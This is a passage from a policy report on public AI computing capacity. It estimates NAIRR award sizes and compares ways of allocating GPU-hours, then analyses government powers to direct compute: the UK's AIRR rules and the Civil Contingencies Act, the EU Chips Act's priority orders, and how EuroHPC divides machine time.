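No total is published, so the average NAIRR award has to be estimated from the machines. The September 2025 list includes 1,360 H100s, counting those built into Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, and 872 A100s. If an A100 is treated as half an H100, these are equivalent to about 1,800 H100s and could supply 15.7 million H100-hours a year.

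NAIRR receives less than half of DeltaAI's time. If it received half the time on every machine, it would have about 7.9 million H100-hours a year to allocate. It has served about 900 teams and educators in two and a half years, or about 360 a year. Each would therefore get an average of about 22,000 H100-hours, equivalent to running two and a half H100s for a year.

The true average is probably lower. Machines need maintenance, some of these were not running when the pilot began, and NAIRR's share may be well below half. But the estimate leaves out donated cloud time and older GPUs. In one known award, David Baker's protein design group at the University of Washington received much less, 5,000 hours on Lonestar, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

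CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in April 2024 that NAIRR's machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, with Summit providing 87.5% of that capacity. It calculated that all the machines together, at full speed, could train Meta's Llama 2-70B in about two days and GPT-4 in 64 days. That is about 240,000 H100-hours for Llama 2-70B and 7.7 million for GPT-4.

Chips reach perhaps 40% of their full speed in training, so training Llama 2-70B would take about 600,000 H100-hours, or 27 average NAIRR awards. GPT-4 would take about 19 million H100-hours, more than all the H100s and A100s on the 2025 list could supply in a year. Both models date from 2023, and the leading developers' recent training runs are much larger.

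Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 8,160 H100-hours, so an average award could cover it more than twice. NAIRR therefore gives academics enough computing time to train small models from scratch or adapt bigger ones, but not to repeat a large company's training run.

### Choosing among too many applicants

Suppose 90 teams each ask for 30,000 GPU-hours, a total of 2.7 million, but the programme has only 900,000. It could divide the available hours in several ways.

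| Method | Teams that get time | GPU-hours each | Teams that get none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full awards to the 30 highest-ranked | 30 | 30,000 | 60 |
| Equal cuts for everyone | 90 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Lottery among the 60 sound proposals | 30 | 30,000 | 60 |

Awarding all the time requested suits projects that are useless unless they finish. The Energy Department's INCITE programme awards time on the department's largest supercomputers by competition. Its latest round received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours. INCITE (2026) describes a four-month review by international experts. Ranking proposals tends to favour applicants with a long record, so INCITE reserves 10% of its time for researchers who earned their doctorates in the past ten years.

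Equal cuts work better for teams that run many small experiments, because a third of the hours is still enough for a third of the experiments. For large training runs, equal cuts are wasteful. If 45 of the 90 teams each need at least 24,000 GPU-hours to finish a model, equal cuts give those teams 10,000 each, and they use 450,000 GPU-hours without finishing any models.

Cuts also give teams a reason to exaggerate their requests. If one team triples its request to 90,000 and the programme cuts every request by the same proportion, that team gets about 29,300 GPU-hours, nearly everything it needed, while the honest teams get about 9,800. If every team does this, each gets 10,000 again and the call looks nine times oversubscribed. Canada's 31% could partly reflect such behaviour, though there is no direct evidence of it.

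ACCESS has two defences against this in its Maximize rounds. First, the panel recommends hours on merit, without considering how many are available, and requires calculations to support them. Second, if the recommended total far exceeds what the machines can supply, a formula cuts large awards by more than small ones and gives priority to projects with NSF grants. That priority helps NSF protect research it has already funded, but it puts teams with other funding at a disadvantage. Teams can appeal against a reduced award within four weeks, although after a formula cut they may have to wait for the panel's next meeting.

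Some research funders, including the British Academy, draw lots among proposals that pass review, but neither ACCESS nor NAIRR appears to do this. With a lottery, reviewers only have to decide which proposals are sound, and they can't favour famous universities when choosing between similar ones. How much a lottery lowers the quality of the chosen projects depends on how well reviewers can rank proposals. If they could reliably identify the best 30 of 60 sound proposals, drawing 30 of the 60 at random would leave out 15 of the best on average. If their rankings within the 60 were mostly noise, the lottery would lower quality very little.

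The programme would do better to ask each team for the smallest useful award. In the invented call, it could give 24,000 GPU-hours each to 15 of the teams with large training runs, chosen by merit or by lot, and divide the remaining 540,000 among the 45 teams running small experiments, giving them 12,000 each. Then 60 teams would do useful work instead of 30. Teams would have a reason to overstate their minimum, so the programme would still need reviewers to check the calculations.

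### Donated credits and the missing statute

Donations let NAIRR offer things that universities do not own, such as commercial models and large clouds, but donors can stop giving. By September 2025 Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's clouds were "on pause", and *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) still listed them that way in January 2026. Microsoft, IBM and the smaller cloud company Voltage Park were still offering time. A researcher who had built software around a paused cloud would have to move it or find money to pay for the cloud.

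Free credits are also good marketing, because students who learn on one company's platform may later pay to stay there. A company might be reluctant to donate computing time for research that embarrasses it. NAIRR reduces this risk by letting teams hide their proposals from companies, but only if they request nothing except government-funded machines. A team that wants to test a company's model with tokens donated by that company doesn't have this protection.

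Government support is not guaranteed either. The 2020 act created the task force but not NAIRR, and in June 2025 *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) noted that Congress had not fully authorised or funded it. The bipartisan CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law, but it had not passed by September 2025. NSF's announcement of the operations centre a year later mentions no new statute. Under the centre's terms, its funding depends on NAIRR's priorities, the centre's performance and the money available.

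Without a statute, NSF can also change NAIRR's purpose. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) lists "increasing diversity of talent" among the pilot's goals. NSF's 2025 call for proposals refers instead to expanding the AI workforce. From April 2025, NSF also cancelled research grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity, including some on deepfake detection, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. These grants were separate from NAIRR awards, but NSF controls both. Brandi Geurkink, who heads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that researchers need safeguards for their independence from both government and companies.

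A statute would make it harder for one administration to close or redirect NAIRR, but Congress could still refuse to fund it in any given year.

### Does NAIRR narrow the gap?

NAIRR is far too small to narrow the gap between universities and leading AI companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using nearly a thousand times the computing power of the H100s and A100s on NAIRR's list. The Texas centre will lead a new NSF computing facility that should add capacity, but the companies are also expanding quickly.

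Shared machine time could do more to narrow the gap between universities, because a professor with one desktop computer gains much more from 5,000 GPU-hours than a group with its own cluster does. The ACCESS panel requires applicants to describe their other computers, which should also help because it lets reviewers favour teams that have none.

Other rules, though, favour teams that already have good machines, because applicants for large awards must show timings from earlier runs and, for NAIRR, experience at a similar scale. Explore and start-up awards are meant to help newcomers collect this evidence, but newcomers have to know that the awards exist and find someone to help with unfamiliar software. Most of the figures showing that research-intensive universities dominate the shared national machines date from before ACCESS simplified its applications. Allen and Taufer ask whether the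 new arrangements will reach poorer institutions, and point out that NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027, while the operations centre is still working out how NAIRR will run.

NSF has asked the centre to define NAIRR's measures of success. The number of teams is the easiest to report, but it would rise even if the same universities kept getting most of the GPU-hours. Publishing the hours requested and granted for each type of institution would show whether NAIRR is changing that.

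## The UK AI Research Resource and Britain's emergency powers

Britain's nearest equivalent to NAIRR is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a small group of supercomputers that researchers and companies use free of charge. The government pays for the machines and sets the rules for using them, so it can replace one user with another without any emergency law. To do the same on a private company's machines, it would need other powers, the broadest of which are in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

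### The machines

AIRR opened in July 2025 with two clusters, after an initial investment of £250 million (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026) lists 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips in Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, and 1,024 Intel accelerators in Dawn, at the University of Cambridge. Each GH200 combines an ordinary processor with an H100-class accelerator. The junior minister Narayan told Parliament that neither cluster's total had changed by April 2026 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

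Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if they all ran constantly (5,448 × 24 × 365). That is about three times what all the H100s and A100s on NAIRR's September 2025 list could supply. Maintenance and gaps between jobs reduce the total. If the chips are in use 85% of the time, they supply about 41 million GPU-hours.

In August 2026 Cambridge began giving users access to Zenith, a newer cluster with AMD chips. It resulted from a £36 million upgrade of Dawn and has six times Dawn's performance, according to company statements in National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*. The government's page *AI Research Resource* now lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith, although the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* page still lists Dawn as part of AIRR. A second public programme helped pay for Zenith, according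 to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, so AIRR may not get all of its computing time.

### The promised twentyfold expansion

In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" to 420 by 2030. One exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the 8-bit peak speed that Epoch AI uses, Isambard-AI's chips reach only about 10.8 exaFLOPS, so the roadmap probably counts a mode in which Nvidia's chips skip some multiplications by zero. This mode doubles the chips' advertised speed, but few training runs use it. On that basis, 420 AI exaFLOPS is equivalent to about 106,000 H100s, a fifth of the capacity of Amazon's Indiana campus at the end of 2025.

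Most of the expansion has yet to happen. Even if each of Dawn's Intel chips counted as a full H100, Isambard-AI and Zenith together would equal at most 11,600 H100s, or 11% of the target.

The biggest planned addition is a £750 million supercomputer. Under DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), £150 million would buy new types of chip for running finished models, another £250 million would buy more specialised hardware, and the remaining £350 million would cover established vendors' hardware and the data centre. The first part should open in early 2028 and the full service in the 2029/30 financial year. In August 2026 the department was still asking which institutions could host the supercomputer.

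The machine will have 20 to 30 megawatts of power. If it had to supply the roughly 94,000 missing H100-equivalents, each could draw at most about 320 watts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a Blackwell B200 needs about 435 watts for the same work, before counting networks and cooling. The 2030 target therefore depends on rented capacity or on chips clearly more efficient than Blackwell, which may well exist by then. AIRR has begun to try renting through its *Cloud access call* (2026), which offered credits with commercial providers and took applications for one week in July.

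### Access routes

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, runs most of the routes into AIRR. Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, runs a separate route for start-ups.

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours per project |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | Up to 20,000 |
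| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Universities, companies and other UK organisations | 50,000–150,000 |
| AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | The same, in six priority fields | 50,000–1.4 million |
| Sovereign AI | A few "strategically significant" start-ups | Up to 1 million |

Gateway and Rapid Access have no closing dates, and teams must use their hours within three months. UKRI intends Gateway for newcomers and for teams that want to test their software before asking for more hours. Under the Innovator rules, a team that had skipped this step spent its first month on trial, and UKRI released the rest of its hours only once the work had proved feasible.

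The largest awards are big by academic standards. A team with 1.4 million GPU-hours can run 160 accelerators for a year, enough to train Llama 2-70B twice.

Applicants to the *AI open access call* (2026) reviewed up to five of each other's proposals, and UKRI rejected anyone who did not submit their reviews on time. UKRI assigned the proposals so that reviewers' scores could not affect the ranking of their own applications. The scores placed each proposal in one of three tiers. Top-tier proposals had first claim on the computing hours, and middle-tier proposals could receive what was left, with a lottery where there were too few hours to go round.

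This method is quick. Applications closed on 17 July and the first projects could start on 24 August, 38 days later, whereas INCITE's expert review in the United States takes four months. But an applicant may know much less about a proposal's subject than a reviewer chosen to review it.

University projects need a leader at lecturer level or above. Companies face an extra condition because free machine time counts as a subsidy. In a small company's industrial research project, compute can be at most 70% of eligible costs. A company that receives GPU-hours worth £700,000 must therefore spend at least £300,000 of its own money on the project.

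### Demand for the machines

UKRI does not seem to have published how many teams applied to each call or how many succeeded, but it did publish how much computing time each call had. The Innovator call had 2 million GPU-hours and the open access call had 8 million, about 17% of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum. Five projects of the largest size would use most of the 8 million, which could otherwise fit 160 of the smallest.

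Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) has the best figures on applications. In three months, Sovereign AI received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, which would take Isambard-AI 1.4 years to supply. The average request was about 335,000 GPU-hours. The total is weak evidence of what start-ups need, because companies have little reason to limit their requests when the machine time is free, and because Sovereign AI was using the total to justify a bigger share.

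Salmon describes an evaluation done for the government by the consultancy London Economics, which counted 414 projects from 43 universities. The consultancy found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users at first, but that the new awards to start-ups were beginning to strain it.

A second consultancy, Technopolis, put current demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and forecast 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of British demand. If the 15% refers to the same demand as the current total, national programmes would supply at least 5 billion GPU-hours a year, over 100 times what Isambard-AI can produce. At least one of the two estimates must therefore be wrong or measure something else. The 15% is more likely to be the problem, since Technopolis acknowledges that its survey probably over-represents people who already use national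 machines.

### Steering capacity without an emergency

Ministers have several ways to direct AIRR's capacity, and none of them requires an emergency.

The government can reserve capacity for particular users. The roadmap guaranteed machine time for the Sovereign AI Unit and for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In June 2026, two months before Zenith opened, the government doubled the compute available to Sovereign AI's start-ups. If the start-ups' share of Isambard-AI rose from 15% to 30%, other users would lose about 7.2 million GPU-hours a year, nearly as much as the whole open access call.

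They can also choose the subjects of calls. The Innovator call supported the government's "missions", such as economic growth and clean energy. *AIRR compute opportunity AI for Science* offered between 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours per project in fields named in a government strategy. The open access call favoured areas such as fusion, materials and medical research. Reviewers scored proposals partly on how well they fitted these priorities.

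After the review, a joint team from UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which now runs AIRR, makes the final decision. The call's guidance does not limit when the team may depart from the reviewers' ranking.

The most direct power is in the call's terms, under which UKRI and the department may pause a project to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling, but not extra hours or money. No outside body has to agree that the other work is more urgent. A minister who wanted Isambard-AI for an epidemic model could use this clause the same day, though clearing the machine without losing work would take longer.

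### Direction or independent review

Ministers can act faster than a review panel. An early *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025) had only 17 questions for applicants. Peer reviewers judge proposals one at a time, so they are also badly placed to decide how to divide capacity between cancer research and start-ups. That is a choice about public money, for which ministers answer to Parliament.

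Safety research is perhaps the best case for a reserved share. The AI Security Institute may need to test a new model within days and can't wait for the next call for applications. Its work may also be repetitive or confidential, so it might score poorly with academic reviewers, who tend to reward originality and open publication.

Independent review protects good projects that ministers have not thought of. Technopolis found that references to AI in research had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% in five years, and concluded that future demand would probably be spread across many disciplines. This evidence, which the government commissioned, gives some reason to keep part of the machine open to every field, although the growth may have started from a tiny base and a paper that mentions AI may not have used a GPU.

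Reviewers with no stake in the outcome are also useful when the government is an investor. Sovereign AI buys shares in start-ups and also awards machine time to start-ups. It judges applicants on criteria that include technical quality, but it could profit if a company it partly owns gets a million free GPU-hours.

The Haldane principle, a convention in British research funding that the Higher Education and Research Act 2017 wrote into law, already divides these jobs. Ministers may set broad priorities, but decisions on individual proposals are best made after an expert assessment such as peer review. The Act requires ministers to take the principle into account when they fund or direct UKRI. The principle was written with grants of money in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers machine time. Applied to AIRR, it would let ministers set the size of each share and leave reviewers to choose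 the projects. That seems sensible, particularly if the government published the shares.

### What the Civil Contingencies Act allows

The pause clause covers only AIRR's own users. To take over a private cluster whose owner refused to rent it, the government could use Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, which lets it make temporary laws called emergency regulations. The King makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King's formal order would cause serious delay.

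The Act recognises three kinds of emergency:

- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom or one of its parts or regions
- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment there
- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security.

Damage to human welfare means loss of life, illness, injury, homelessness or damage to property. It also includes disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel, or to communications, transport or health services. Computing is not on the list, so a shortage of accelerators for British start-ups would not qualify, though a cyberattack that stopped banks from making payments probably would.

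Section 21 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* adds three conditions. The emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. New provision must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it. The need must be urgent. Regulations count as necessary if relying on existing law would risk serious delay, or if existing law might not be effective enough. Whoever makes the regulations must also be satisfied that they are appropriate, proportionate to the emergency and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

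Regulations that pass these tests can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They can suspend other laws, let officials give orders, and requisition or confiscate property with or without compensation. They can make disobedience a crime punishable by up to three months in prison. They cannot conscript anyone into the armed forces, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act.

The government must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and Parliament can amend or cancel them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, although the government can make new ones. To hold 20,000 accelerators for 90 days, the government would need three successive sets of regulations, each approved by both Houses. An American agency could place a rated order for the same capacity without a vote in Congress.

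### Would the Act cover a data centre?

A data centre and its machines are property, so emergency regulations could allow the government to requisition them. The Act does not mention requisitioning services, but the powers it lists are only examples. Since Parliament could pass a law requiring a cloud company to run the government's jobs, emergency regulations could probably require it too. The regulations would apply to machines in Britain even if their owner was American, but could do little about machines abroad.

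The link to the emergency is harder to establish. During an epidemic, ministers would have to show why they needed that cluster to limit the harm. A forecast of hospital admissions due next week might justify a requisition, but training a general-purpose model that might help in a future epidemic would be neither urgent nor clearly proportionate. Ministers would also have to explain why Isambard-AI, which they could clear under the pause clause, was not enough.

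Compensation is also uncertain. The Act allows requisition without payment, but human rights law normally requires a state to pay a reasonable amount for property it takes, so a cloud company would have a good claim. A customer who lost a rented cluster might argue that its contract was property too. That argument failed in the American *Omnia* case, but a British court might decide differently.

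It is also unclear whether regulations could make the company's engineers keep working. The only compulsory service the Act rules out is military conscription, and the Convention's ban on forced labour has an exception for emergencies that threaten the life or well-being of the community. It is doubtful that this exception would cover keeping a GPU cluster running. Even if it did, the staff could still strike, because regulations cannot ban strikes.

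No court has settled these points, because no government appears to have used Part 2 since Parliament passed it in 2004. In March 2020 ministers responded to the COVID-19 pandemic with a new law instead, the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in six days. A company could use that precedent to argue that emergency regulations are unnecessary whenever Parliament can sit. If a court found that regulations breached Convention rights, it could strike them down, which it cannot do to an Act of Parliament.

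## The European Union: priority orders for chips and time on EuroHPC machines

In a chip shortage, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can make certain factories put some customers' orders first. It can direct machine time only on the Union's share of the supercomputers that the EU funds with national governments through a joint body called EuroHPC. It cannot make a cloud company hand over machine time, and the EU has no ready-made equivalent to the emergency regulations under which British ministers could try to requisition a private cluster.

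### Declaring a semiconductor crisis

The Chips Act of September 2023 sets two conditions for using its crisis procedure. Serious disruption to chip supply or trade must have caused significant shortages, and those shortages must prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products enough to seriously harm critical sectors.

1. A national authority that learns of a risk of serious disruption alerts the Commission.
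2. The Commission calls an extraordinary meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, on which each member state has one vote, and consults other countries.
3. The Commission assesses whether the two conditions hold. If it finds "concrete and reliable evidence", it may propose a crisis stage to the Council, where national ministers sit.
4. The Council may activate the crisis stage by qualified majority, which normally means 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population. The stage lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can prolong it more than once.

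The European Parliament has no vote, but the Commission must report to it at least every three months. All emergency measures end when the crisis stage ends.

Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026) points out that the act does not define terms such as "significant shortages", which gives the Commission considerable discretion. The evidence requirement limits that discretion somewhat, because suspicion alone would not meet it. The act sets no deadline for the Commission's assessment or the Council's vote, so the procedure could easily take weeks, compared with hours for an urgent American rated order.

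The Council does not appear to have activated the crisis stage. In autumn 2025 a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese authorities over the chipmaker Nexperia disrupted supplies to European carmakers. The Dutch government intervened under its own Goods Availability Act of 1952, without waiting for the EU.

### Which plants the Commission can order

During a crisis stage, the Commission can send priority-rated orders to three groups:

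- **Integrated production facilities and open EU foundries.** These are plants that bring a kind of chipmaking, or of equipment for it, that the EU does not yet have in any substantial way. Open foundries also make chips for other companies. A company applies for the status, and the Commission decides within six months.
- **Chip companies that accepted the obligation in return for public money.**
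- **Any chip company in the EU that is subject to a foreign priority order.** The company must tell the Commission about the foreign order. If that order significantly affects critical sectors, the Commission can impose one of its own.

Most chip companies can avoid these orders by not applying for the status and not accepting subsidies that carry this condition. A company with the status gets faster permits and may get state aid, and in return it must accept priority orders. If the Commission withdraws a plant's status because the plant no longer qualifies, the plant loses the benefits but must still accept these orders for as long as the status was due to last.

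The rule about foreign orders is relevant to the American system. Suppose a German plant makes power chips for an American defence contractor, and the US government persuades or compels the plant to put that contractor first. A European hospital supplier could lose its place in the queue. The Commission could then order the plant to put the hospital supplier first, and the act does not specify which order the company should fill first. Plants with the special status must give an assurance that no such foreign obligation could undermine their duties to the EU.

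### What an order requires

The Commission may issue a priority-rated order only as a last resort. It must consult the Board and hear the company's views on whether the order is feasible. It must drop the order if the plant lacks the capability or capacity to fill it, or if filling it would threaten the company's survival or cause similar hardship.

To qualify, the customer must belong to a critical sector or supply one, and must already have tried to protect itself, for instance by using its stockpiles. The Commission can ask for proof. American rules do not require an agency to show that it prepared for the shortage before it places a rated order.

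A priority order takes precedence over the plant's other obligations, and the company is not liable for breaches of contract that are necessary to comply. Displaced customers therefore bear their own losses, as they do in the United States. The company receives a "fair and reasonable" price, which the Commission may base on average market prices over recent years. In a shortage, that price could be well below what other customers would pay.

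A company that refuses, deliberately or through gross negligence, faces a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day. For a company with sales of €1 billion a year, that is about €41,000 a day, or €2.5 million over 60 working days. This is much more than the $10,000 fine in the US act, though the EU penalty doesn't include prison. A company could still profit by refusing if another customer offered enough. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the penalty.

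The crisis stage also gives the Commission two milder powers. It can require companies in the chip supply chain to report their production capabilities, capacity and current disruptions, with fines of up to €300,000 for false, incomplete or late answers. If two or more member states ask, it can also buy chips on behalf of every state that wants to take part, and it may pay for production in exchange for a priority right to the output. Joint purchasing stops governments from bidding against each other, but it does not increase the supply of chips.

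### Why the act does not reach a cloud operator

The Commission can order only "crisis-relevant products", which the act defines as semiconductors, intermediate products, and raw and processed materials, so it cannot order machine time. The act also defines the semiconductor supply chain as the activities involved in producing chips. A cloud company comes after that chain, so the Commission could not even require it to report how many accelerators it has.

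A cloud company is more likely to benefit from a priority order than to receive one. If it runs systems for hospitals or power grids, it could argue that it supplies a critical sector and needs chips to keep its machines running.

Those chips would probably not be accelerators, however. According to Freshfields, the EU makes less than 10% of the world's chips and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones. It gives the example of a war, blockade or natural disaster that stops the manufacturer responsible for about 90% of leading-edge production. This would arguably meet both conditions for a crisis, but the Commission's orders would help least in such a case, because hardly any European plant could make the missing chips. The new TSMC-led plant in Dresden is designed to make older types of chip, mainly for cars and industry.

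Governments could still use other powers over a cloud operator. Article 122 of the EU's main treaty lets the Council adopt emergency economic measures, as it did in 2022 to reduce gas consumption. National laws may go further. France's defence code, for instance, lets the state requisition services as well as goods. But a French order covers only machines within French jurisdiction, and a company with data centres in five member states could face five different sets of rules.

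### The 2024 regulation: requests a company can refuse

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, also on EUR-Lex, has applied since May 2026 and covers crises that disrupt trade or movement within the EU. The Council can activate an emergency mode for up to six months at a time and adopt a list of crisis-relevant goods and services, which could include cloud computing.

The Commission may then ask companies to prioritise certain orders, but only orders for goods, so it could not use this power to ask for machine time. The power also excludes semiconductors, because the Chips Act covers them. Companies can refuse, and the Commission must state this explicitly in its request.

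The exclusion might not apply to complete servers, because it covers materials and components, and a server is a finished machine. The Commission could therefore plausibly ask a manufacturer to deliver servers to a hospital network first, even though it could not ask for the accelerators inside them.

| | Chips Act (2023) | Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who activates it | Council | Council |
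| Longest first period | 12 months | 6 months |
| What the Commission can prioritise | Chips, intermediate products and materials | Listed goods, but not chips |
| Which companies | Plants with special status, some subsidised companies, and those under foreign orders | Any in the EU that make or supply the goods |
| Can the company refuse? | No, unless it is unable or would suffer serious hardship | Yes |
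| Highest penalty | 1.5% of daily turnover per working day | €100,000, only after accepting |

Once a company accepts a request, it must comply, and it is protected from contract claims. A company could use this protection to get out of a bad deal, so the regulation withdraws it if the company's sole purpose was to avoid an earlier contract. The price must also reflect what the company gives up by serving the new customer, so a voluntary request may well pay better than a compulsory Chips Act order.

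Other parts of the regulation would be more useful in a compute shortage. Member states can buy or rent listed services together, with the Commission negotiating for them, so they could jointly rent a cluster at the market price. They also may not restrict the provision of services between EU countries if the restriction would cause or worsen a shortage of listed services. If cloud computing were on the list, Ireland could not reserve its data centres' capacity for Irish users while Belgian hospitals went without.

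### The 2026 proposals

The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), proposed on 3 June 2026, would replace the Chips Act. Freshfields explains that the conditions for a crisis would stay essentially the same, but the Commission could send orders to more kinds of company, including makers of equipment and materials and some chip designers. Orders could still go only to companies that hold a special status or have accepted the duty to fulfil them in return for public support. The Commission could also demand information earlier, after receiving an alert but before the Council declares a crisis.

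The proposal lists digital infrastructure among the critical sectors, which strengthens the case that a data centre could benefit. It still covers chips and their inputs, not machine time. According to BILL's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the proposal was still at first reading in November 2026. A briefing hosted by Astrid gives the second quarter of 2027 as the target for adoption.

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed the same day, aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It would simplify permits and have the Commission monitor how much compute the EU has and needs. It contains no power to make a cloud operator run a government's job first. The closest provision is the EuroCloud Federation, through which public bodies could voluntarily share their own data centres and charge no more than the cost.

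The proposal deals much more with foreign governments' emergency powers. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, and the Commission worries that their home governments could interrupt the service. The proposal would therefore set four levels of independence for cloud services and specify which level public bodies need for sensitive work. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) explains that the third level generally excludes foreign-controlled providers, although the Commission could make exceptions for particular countries.

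To qualify for an exception, a country must have no measures that compel a cloud provider to "degrade or disrupt" its service. The US Defense Production Act looks very much like such a measure, because a rated order could displace European customers. On a strict reading, American providers could not reach the third level while the act is in force. The Commission might read the condition less strictly, because most large countries and several EU members have emergency powers over industry.

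This approach protects public bodies from an American order by moving their work elsewhere. It does not give the EU more capacity in an emergency, and it may leave public bodies with fewer suppliers to choose from. The Parliament and the Council must still agree to both proposals and could change them.

### How EuroHPC divides a machine's time

EuroHPC, set up in 2018, buys supercomputers that universities and research centres run. Its members include the Union and most European countries. Under its 2021 regulation, the Union pays up to half the cost of buying and operating the largest machines, and up to 35% of the purchase price of medium-sized ones. The Union receives computing time in proportion to its funding, and the host country, or a group of countries that paid together, gets the rest.

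LUMI, in Finland, is an example of group ownership. Half of its time belongs to the Union, and a consortium of countries divides the other half in proportion to what each contributed. At JUPITER, in Germany, the national half belongs to one country. JUPITER has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Britain's Isambard-AI.

Each country decides who may use its own share. For the Union's share, EuroHPC runs calls that are open to researchers across the participating countries:

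- **Benchmark and Development access** provides a small amount of time for testing or improving software. EuroHPC mainly checks whether the project is technically suitable.
- **Regular and Extreme Scale access** is for large research projects. EuroHPC first checks that the software can use the machine efficiently, and outside scientists then review the proposal.
- **AI Factory access** is mainly for start-ups and small companies. An AI Factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help companies use it. Beginners can apply for "Playground" access and experienced teams for "Fast Lane", both with light checks, while "Large Scale" requests go through a fuller evaluation.

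Most of this time is free, including for small companies' research and innovation. Companies must pay to use the machines for ordinary commercial work, which the regulation limits to 20% of the Union's time.

### Following 43.8 million GPU-hours

If the Union paid for half of a machine with 10,000 accelerators, its share would be 43.8 million GPU-hours a year before downtime (10,000 × 24 × 365 ÷ 2). If it paid for 35%, its share would be 30.7 million.

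The new cloud proposal would give some AI projects first claim on these hours. A group of three or more member states could pool their computing time for a "frontier AI priority project", which would develop models at or near the current state of the art. The Union would then have to contribute at least as much of its own EuroHPC time, to the extent that it had enough available. The table shows an invented year in which the states contribute 10 million GPU-hours, paying companies use their full 20%, and EuroHPC keeps 5% for testing and development.

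| Use of the Union's share | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Commercial work, at the legal limit | 8.76 million |
| Matching time for a frontier AI project | 10 million |
| Benchmark and Development access | 2.19 million |
| Research calls and free AI Factory access | 22.85 million |

Researchers and start-ups would have just over half of the Union's time left to compete for, enough for about 45 projects of 500,000 GPU-hours each. If downtime limited the machine to useful work 85% of the time and the other uses kept their full hours, the last row would fall to about 16.3 million GPU-hours, or 32 projects.

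One frontier project could therefore displace around 20 research projects without any scientific panel comparing them. The Commission would choose frontier projects through an open call, but on different criteria, such as how pioneering they are and how many states take part. The states would also influence how much computing time frontier projects receive, because the Union would have to match every GPU-hour they pool. The research calls would have to absorb the loss, although this may be a reasonable way to build a European model.

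### Access in an emergency

Under the 2021 regulation, EuroHPC's executive director grants direct access without a call for applications when the Commission requests it for work that the Union considers essential for emergency services, crisis management, or security and defence. Neither a scientific panel nor the Council has to approve the request. This resembles the British government's power to pause projects on Isambard-AI.

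It is unclear whether the Commission has ever used this provision in a real emergency. EuroHPC has given computing time outside its ordinary calls for proposals to Destination Earth, the Commission's project to simulate the climate and extreme weather in detail. This shows that direct access works, but Destination Earth is a planned, long-running programme, so it doesn't show how quickly EuroHPC could free up a machine.

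An emergency job could be large without using much of the Union's yearly share. An epidemic model that needed 5,000 accelerators for 30 days would take 3.6 million GPU-hours, or about 8% of that share. If it needed all 10,000 accelerators, it would use the same number of hours in 15 days, but the host country's researchers would have to stop work too, and the Union would have to give them back their time later. The host would need to cooperate, since its staff run the machine.

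The Union can direct only its share of public machines in this way. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Indiana campus alone had roughly 20 times JUPITER's computing power.

### Results and complaints

In 2024 the Commission announced the four winners of its Large AI Grand Challenge, a competition for start-ups that received 94 proposals. The winners shared 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and the Italian machine Leonardo. One of them, the Latvian company Tilde, used its 2 million hours to train a language model with 30 billion parameters for European languages. These are large awards for small companies, but only about 4% of proposals succeeded.

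The complaint about delay is mostly fair. EuroHPC chose the site for JUPITER in June 2022, and the machine was inaugurated in September 2025, more than three years later. The largest private sites take less than two years. Part of the difference comes from public procurement and the need for several governments to agree on funding. Chips improve so quickly that a year's delay leaves researchers with a considerably slower machine than they could have had, unless the contract lets EuroHPC switch to a newer model.

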